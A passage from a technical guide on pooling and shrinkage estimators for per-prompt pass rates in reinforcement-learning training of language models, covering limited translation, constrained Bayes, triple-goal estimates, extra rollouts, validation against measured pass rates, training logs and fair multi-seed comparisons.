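r + λ(M − r), if this moves r by at most D

r moved by exactly D toward M, otherwise

*Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) describes the rule as a compromise between the Bayes estimate, which is best on average if the prior is right, and a minimax estimate, which limits the worst case.

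With the narrow prior, limiting shrinkage to D = 0.2 lowers the estimate after one success in four from 0.51 to 0.45, so the model declines. For each such prompt, declining reduces expected reward by 0.01 if the narrow prior is right but increases it by 0.34 if the two-group prior is right.

Limited translation does not help the easy prompts in the original example. Linear shrinkage moves a success rate of 0.75 by 0.03, which is enough to cross the threshold but far too little to trigger the limit. The limit protects prompts with extreme results, but prompts close to the threshold need a better prior or more data.

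Balanced loss, which Datta and Ghosh review, also restrains pooling. It penalizes an estimate's distance from the observed data as well as from the true value. If distance from the data has weight w, λ is multiplied by 1 − w. With w = 0.5 and the narrow prior, one success gives an estimate of 0.38. Unlike a limit on how far estimates can move, balanced loss weakens pooling for every prompt, including those that benefit from it.

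### Constrained Bayes and triple-goal estimates

Two other methods correct the under-dispersion of posterior means. They are useful for describing a batch, but they can make individual decisions worse.

**Constrained Bayes.** Louis and Ghosh's estimator stretches the posterior means away from their average until their variance matches the estimated variance of the true values:

estimate = average + ω × (posterior mean − average)

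ω = √(1 + average posterior variance / variance of posterior means)

Under linear shrinkage with a common λ, this replaces the weight 1 − λ on the prompt's own result with √(1 − λ). In the two-group batch, the weight rises from 0.72 to 0.85. The estimate after three successes rises from 0.72 to 0.735, still below the threshold.

Stretching can also reverse a correct decision. Suppose the narrow beta prior is right and the threshold is 0.75. After four successes in four attempts, the posterior mean is 0.71, so the model should decline. Constrained Bayes gives 0.81, so the model answers and loses 0.17 on average.

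**Triple-goal estimates.** Shen and Louis (1998) designed a set of estimates to perform well on three goals: the distribution of the true values, their ranking and the individual values. The method has three steps:

1. Average the prompts' posterior distributions to estimate the distribution of pass rates.
2. Rank the prompts by their expected rank under the posterior.
3. Give the prompt ranked i out of n the value at the quantile (2i − 1)/(2n) of the estimated distribution.

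*Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) does this with 5,000 draws from a normal approximation to each site's posterior. With four rollouts, draws from a beta or mixture posterior would be more appropriate.

In the two-group batch, the estimated distribution has 20% of its weight at 0.05 and 80% at 0.8, so Step 3 gives 0.05 to the lowest-ranked fifth of the prompts. That fifth includes all the prompts with no successes and about two thirds of those with one success. The other third of the one-success prompts get 0.8, although their results are the same. Answering one of them loses 1.68 on average. The method gets the distribution exactly right, but it does so by giving some prompts estimates that contradict their own results.

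Simulations also show that the best method depends on the goal. In *The Geometry of Informativeness*, Lee (2026) compared these methods on simulated multisite trials under 702 combinations of settings. Posterior means had the lowest typical error for individual sites in all 702. Constrained Bayes recovered the distribution of effects better than posterior means did in 694, and triple-goal estimates did so in 688. Lee also notes that when every site has the same precision, shrinkage by a common factor leaves the ranking unchanged, so this shrinkage doesn't help a trainer who only wants to rank prompts with equal numbers of rollouts.

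Ginestet tested decisions at a threshold one standard deviation above the mean, using the correct model. Compared with the best possible rule, the expected number of misclassified units was higher by:

| Estimate | Normal model | Skewed (gamma) model |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior means | 0% | 2–3% |
| Constrained Bayes | 10–12% | 23–34% |
| Triple-goal | 10–20% | 28–34% |
| Raw estimates | 37–57% | 63–73% |

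Constrained Bayes matches only the mean and variance, so it can also misrepresent a batch with two groups. In Ginestet's simulated maps where each area had one of two risk levels, it often estimated the quartiles of risk poorly, while triple-goal estimates were close to the best possible. These comparisons judge each method by the fitted model's posterior, so they can't measure the harm from a wrong prior. *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009) warns that triple-goal estimates are sensitive to the assumed prior.

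### More rollouts where they could change the decision

Extra rollouts add information about the prompt itself, so the estimate depends less on the prior. They are most useful on prompts where the trainer could gain the most reward by learning the true pass rate p, which may not be the prompts with estimates closest to the threshold. If the current decision is to decline, the gain is the average of (1 + c)p − c over the plausible pass rates, counting negative values as zero. If the decision is to answer, it is the average of c − (1 + c)p, counted the same way.

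| Successes out of 4 | Exact posterior mean | Decision | Largest possible gain per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | Decline | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.33 | Decline | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.78 | Answer | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.80 | Answer | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.80 | Answer | <0.001 |

Sampling again is most useful for prompts with one success, although their estimate is far from the 0.75 threshold. Prompts with three successes are close to the threshold but almost certainly easy, so sampling them again would waste compute.

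Giving four more rollouts to the prompts with one or two successes increases total rollouts by 18%. With the correct prior, this raises the average reward from 0.148 to 0.158, out of a possible 0.160. A trainer using linear shrinkage would more likely resample the prompts with three successes, whose estimate is 0.72. That takes 33% more rollouts and raises the average reward from 0.066 to only 0.092, which is still below the 0.148 that the correct prior gives with the original four rollouts.

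The remedies are designed for different goals, so their rewards in the two-group batch differ. Separate pools, limited translation and constrained Bayes use linear shrinkage here, while the triple-goal estimates use the correct prior.

| Remedy | Goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture or nonparametric prior, fitted correctly | Best decision for each prompt | 0.148 |
| Separate pools with 90% accurate labels | Better targets when groups are known in advance | 0.124 |
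| Limited translation with D = 0.2 | Protection for prompts with extreme results | 0.066 |
| Constrained Bayes | Correct spread of estimates | 0.066 |
| Triple-goal estimates | Correct distribution and good ranking | 0.116 |
| Correct prior and four extra rollouts for uncertain prompts | Fewer mistakes from small groups | 0.158 |

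## Checking an estimator before and during training

To find out before training which of these remedies suits a particular set of prompts, a trainer can run the competing estimators on a saved checkpoint, using prompts whose pass rates the trainer has already measured almost exactly.

### Measuring the true pass rates

1. Choose about 300 prompts from the training set. If hard prompts are rare, include extra ones and weight the results to match the training mix.
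2. Draw 128 to 256 rollouts per prompt and treat the success rate as the true pass rate. If the model can abstain, instruct it to answer, so that every rollout is an attempt.
3. Draw new groups of the training size, arrange them in batches of the training size, and compute each estimator exactly as the training code would, including its estimate of λ.
4. Compare the estimates with the measured pass rates, and repeat with at least 20 batches.

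The comparison should include the raw group mean, the batch mean, the shrunken mean and, if there is a prediction, the prediction alone and combined with the group's results. The best λ changes as the model learns, so it is better to compare them on checkpoints from early, middle and late in a previous run than on a single checkpoint.

Estimating pass rates for 300 prompts with 256 rollouts each takes 76,800 rollouts, as many as 75 training steps with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. Using 128 rollouts per prompt instead halves this total and raises the standard error of a pass rate near 0.5 from 0.031 to 0.044. The groups of eight used to test the estimator need to come from new rollouts. If they are drawn from the same 128 rollouts that supplied the reference pass rate, the raw mean's squared error looks 6% too small, which biases the comparison against pooling.

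In the BASIS experiments, Gong and colleagues drew up to eight new rollouts per prompt and used the first one, two, four or eight of them to test each group size. Sharing rollouts this way makes the comparison between sizes less noisy.

### Errors, decisions and lost reward

Overall squared error is the main check on an estimator used as a baseline, but if the estimate is used for labels or abstention rewards, the trainer also needs the error in each band of true difficulty. Gong and colleagues used five equal bands and found that the batch mean was least accurate on easy and hard prompts, while group means were least accurate in the middle, where rewards vary most.

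A calculated example, using a hypothetical batch, shows why the bands matter. In this batch, 95% of prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and 5% have a pass rate of 0.2, with four rollouts per prompt. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so the threshold is 0.5, and the model answers when an estimate is at or above it. The λ that minimizes squared error is 0.50.

| Estimator | Squared error, all prompts | Squared error, easy | Squared error, hard | Hard prompts answered | Reward lost per prompt |
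|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw group mean | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 18% | 0.008 |
| Batch mean | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.442 | 100% | 0.030 |
| Shrunken mean | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.121 | 59% | 0.018 |
| Lookup table | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 18% | 0.008 |

Shrinkage halves the average squared error overall but triples it on hard prompts. The model then answers most of the prompts it should decline, and the lost reward more than doubles. A trainer who looked only at the overall error would choose the shrunken mean over the raw one.

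The lookup table in the last row gives the exact posterior mean from the previous section, calculated from the measured pass rates instead of an assumed prior. After k successes, it is:

Σ pᵢ P(k | pᵢ) / Σ P(k | pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the measured pass rate of prompt i and P(k | pᵢ) is the binomial probability of k successes. Comparing this table with the shrunken estimates is a direct test of the prior:

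| Successes out of 4 | Shrunken mean | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The gap at one success causes the wrong decisions. A trainer could use the lookup table as the estimator, but would need to update it as the model changes.

The lookup table also has a larger squared error on hard prompts than the raw mean, but it leads to the same decisions. A rise in error on hard prompts is therefore a reason to measure the lost reward, which shows whether the error matters.

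Lost reward is also easier to measure than the share of wrong decisions. Even with 256 rollouts, a prompt with a measured pass rate of 0.76 could have a true pass rate on either side of a 0.75 threshold, so the correct decision is uncertain. However, expected reward is linear in the pass rate, so this noise averages out when the trainer compares the rewards from two estimators' decisions.

### Checking the intervals

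Some rules use an interval or a probability instead of a single estimate. For example, a rule might label a prompt "I don't know" only if its pass rate is very likely below the threshold. For these rules, the trainer should count how often the intervals contain the measured pass rate, again by band. In the illustrative batch, the usual 95% interval under the normal model is the shrunken estimate plus or minus 0.21. It contains the true pass rate for 95% of the easy prompts and none of the hard ones. Overall coverage is 90%, which is close enough to 95% that a check without bands could miss the problem.

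The largest test of this kind on language models is a benchmarking study, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024). Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues estimated the accuracy of four small models on individual topics and tasks within larger sets of questions. They combined the accuracy observed on each topic or task with a regression prediction, using the Fay–Herriot weights but a more flexible regression. They drew 1,000 small samples from each dataset and compared the resulting estimates with accuracy on the full dataset.

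On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimate had on average 30% less squared error than a subgroup's own accuracy and 20% less than the regression alone. When every subgroup had the same number of questions, the median errors relative to the subgroup's own accuracy were:

| Questions per subgroup | Regression alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
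| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The regression becomes a worse choice as the data grow, while the combined estimate keeps an advantage. Most of the regression's value came from two inputs, which model was answering and how confident it was. Removing the text embeddings and task features made little difference, so a trainer should check that topic information improves predictions before using it to define pools.

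Pooling did not always help. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, the combined estimate had a squared error of 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for the raw accuracy. The raw accuracies were already precise, so there was little noise for pooling to remove.

The 95% intervals around the combined estimates were about 20% narrower than those around the raw ones, and on most datasets the narrower intervals contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time. But the method guarantees coverage only on average across subgroups. Fogliato and colleagues warn against minimizing average error when only some of the subgroups are of interest. That warning applies to abstention because the prompts of interest there are often unusual.

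### When shrinkage did not help

Two other studies found conditions in which pooling helped little or did some harm. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to the human ratings that train reward models. People use rating scales differently, so Raj fitted a slope and an offset for each person to convert the model's score into that person's rating, then shrank both toward the population average. Across 1,394 people, this reduced the typical prediction error by 8.6% compared with one shared conversion, while personal conversions without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%.

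With only about three ratings per person, shrinkage did worse than the shared conversion. It did better from five ratings onward, while the unshrunken fits needed 20 to match the shared conversion. Raj attributes the failure at three ratings to the trade-off between bias and variance, but the estimated weights were probably inaccurate at that sample size. With the correct weights, partial pooling can't do worse on average than full pooling, because full pooling is a special case of it. Trainers with two to four rollouts per prompt face a similar risk, which is a reason to include the batch mean in every test.

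Raj's other checks are also useful for prompts:

- Shrinking only the offsets gave a 7.5% improvement, and some improvement remained even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning each person's usual rating. A trainer can shuffle a predictor's outputs across prompts in the same way. If the improvement remains, the predictor is not the cause.
- The improvement fell to 7.6% when Raj predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.9% when whole conversations were held out. A predictor of pass rates likewise needs a test on later checkpoints and new prompts.
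- A formula predicted the improvement to within 0.2 percentage points on four sets of continuous ratings. On a set of five-level preferences, it predicted 18.0% and the actual figure was 0.5%. Rewards of 0 and 1 are also far from normally distributed, so a trainer should measure the gain instead of relying on a formula.

Shrinkage helped 72% of the people and hurt 28%. Raj recommends a separate check on unusual raters when decisions depend on them.

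The choice of pooling target can also make shrinkage ineffective. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested shrinkage on 1,587 forecasts of future events by GPT-5.1 with web search. For each forecast question, a language model wrote several related ones, including its opposite, mutually exclusive alternatives, and stricter or looser versions. The team then used the capped James–Stein formula to shrink each forecast toward the average for its cluster of related questions.

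| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| James–Stein | −0.9% |
| Separate noise estimate for each question | −1.6% |
| James–Stein on the log-odds | +2.3% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |

The shrinkage methods already used those ten forecasts to estimate the noise. Averaging the forecasts helped about seven times as much as applying the basic James–Stein formula.

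This is probably because related questions can have dissimilar answers. The probabilities of an event and its opposite always average 0.5, so that average is a poor value to shrink toward, just as a topic mean is for an unusual prompt.

### What to log during training

A good result on a checkpoint can stop holding once the model changes, so the trainer should keep checking. For the estimator, the useful quantities are λ, the average reward variance within prompts and the between-prompt variance s, with sampling noise subtracted. For correct-or-wrong rewards, these must agree with the batch mean M:

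M(1 − M) ≈ average reward variance within prompts + s

In the varied batch from earlier sections, M is 0.65, so the left side is 0.2275. The right side is 0.1375 + 0.09, which is also 0.2275. If s still contained the noise from four rollouts, it would be 0.124 and the right side would be 0.262, so this check catches the double counting of noise described earlier. If the model can abstain, the calculation should use only the rollouts in which it attempts an answer.

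A slow fall in λ is normal. Zeng and colleagues found that their average λ fell during training. As a model becomes more consistent, its rewards vary less within each prompt, so the group mean becomes more reliable.

The trainer can also compare baselines without knowing any true pass rates, by computing the average of (r − b)² for each one on the same rollouts. The formula in the first section implies that these averages differ only by the baselines' squared error, so the baseline with the lowest average is the most accurate. The baseline for each rollout must leave out that rollout's own reward. Otherwise, with groups of four, an ordinary group mean would appear 25% better than a perfect baseline.

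Checking the estimated value of abstention requires a fixed panel of prompts, such as 40 in each of five difficulty bands. Every 50 steps, the trainer can draw eight ordinary rollouts and eight forced attempts per prompt. This adds 3,200 rollouts, about 6% of the 51,200 that training uses over those steps with batches of 1,024. The policy update should exclude the added rollouts.

The panel gives the abstention rate and the forced accuracy in each band. The trainer should also log the number of attempts per prompt in ordinary training batches, including the share of prompts with none, because an average can hide prompts that the model never attempts. The trainer should update the bands regularly from the forced attempts. Otherwise, a prompt that the model has learned to solve would still count as hard, and answering it would look like a mistake.

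| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| λ stays near 0.5 although the prompts are similar | s still contains sampling noise | The variance identity above |
| λ is often exactly 1 | The batch is small, or its prompts are too alike to separate | A larger batch, or variances from several recent batches |
| λ jumps when the topic changes | The estimate of s comes from one topic at a time | Mixed batches, or a separate s for each topic |
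| The pooled baseline has a larger average (r − b)² than the leave-one-out mean | λ is too high or the prediction is out of date | A lower λ and a new fit of the predictor |
| Abstention rates converge across bands | Over-shrinkage in a label or reward, or shared parameters spreading one decision to all prompts | A run with fixed rewards and no per-prompt estimate |
| Easy prompts show more abstention but steady forced accuracy | The model is collapsing into abstaining | The penalty, and whether average accuracy is below the threshold |
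| Many prompts have no attempts | The prior alone determines their estimates | Forced attempts |
| A hard prompt's estimate rises without new rollouts | Discounting is moving it toward the prior mean | The age of the estimate |

Some of these signs also have harmless explanations. The correct λ may be about 0.5, as in the illustrative batch, and abstention rates will converge if the model learns to solve the hard prompts. Forced accuracy distinguishes that improvement from a failure.

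### A fair training comparison

Better estimates don't always produce a better model, so the last test is a set of complete training runs, with several seeds per method. In Zeng and colleagues' grade-school maths experiments, final accuracy with the shrinkage and leave-one-out baselines varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.65 percentage points. With that much noise, a comparison needs about 11 seeds per method to detect a true difference of 0.8 points four times out of five. With five seeds, it would reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 points or more.

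For each seed, every method should use the same prompts in the same order. The methods should also share a divisor, clipping rule and schedule for choosing the final checkpoint, so that only the estimator differs.

Equal compute is hard to arrange because methods given the same number of rollouts can still differ in passes through the data and running time. Gong and colleagues gave every method 512 rollouts per step, so methods with eight rollouts per prompt used 64 prompts per step and single-rollout methods used 512. Over 300 steps, the eight-rollout methods made 1.1 passes through the data and the single-rollout methods made 8.8. GRPO took 15.5 hours with eight rollouts per prompt and 20.7 hours with one rollout and no baseline. A comparison should report total rollouts, passes through the data and hours, and should count any cached rollouts, forced attempts and predictor training.

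The comparison also needs a strong, simple alternative. In the same experiments, BASIS finished 28.1 points ahead of single-rollout GRPO with no baseline, but only about four points ahead of the batch-mean baseline, as reported earlier. With the GSPO training objective, the batch mean finished 1.4 points ahead of BASIS, though after training for twice as many steps. The batch mean should therefore get the same learning-rate search as the new method. A run with λ fixed at the new method's average value would show whether estimating λ at every step helps.

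The trainer should compare methods question by question, because questions usually differ in difficulty far more than methods differ in performance. Yuan and colleagues did this by resampling their test questions 10,000 times, keeping related questions together, and recalculating the average difference between methods each time. Resampling measures the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, but measuring the uncertainty from training still requires runs with separate seeds.
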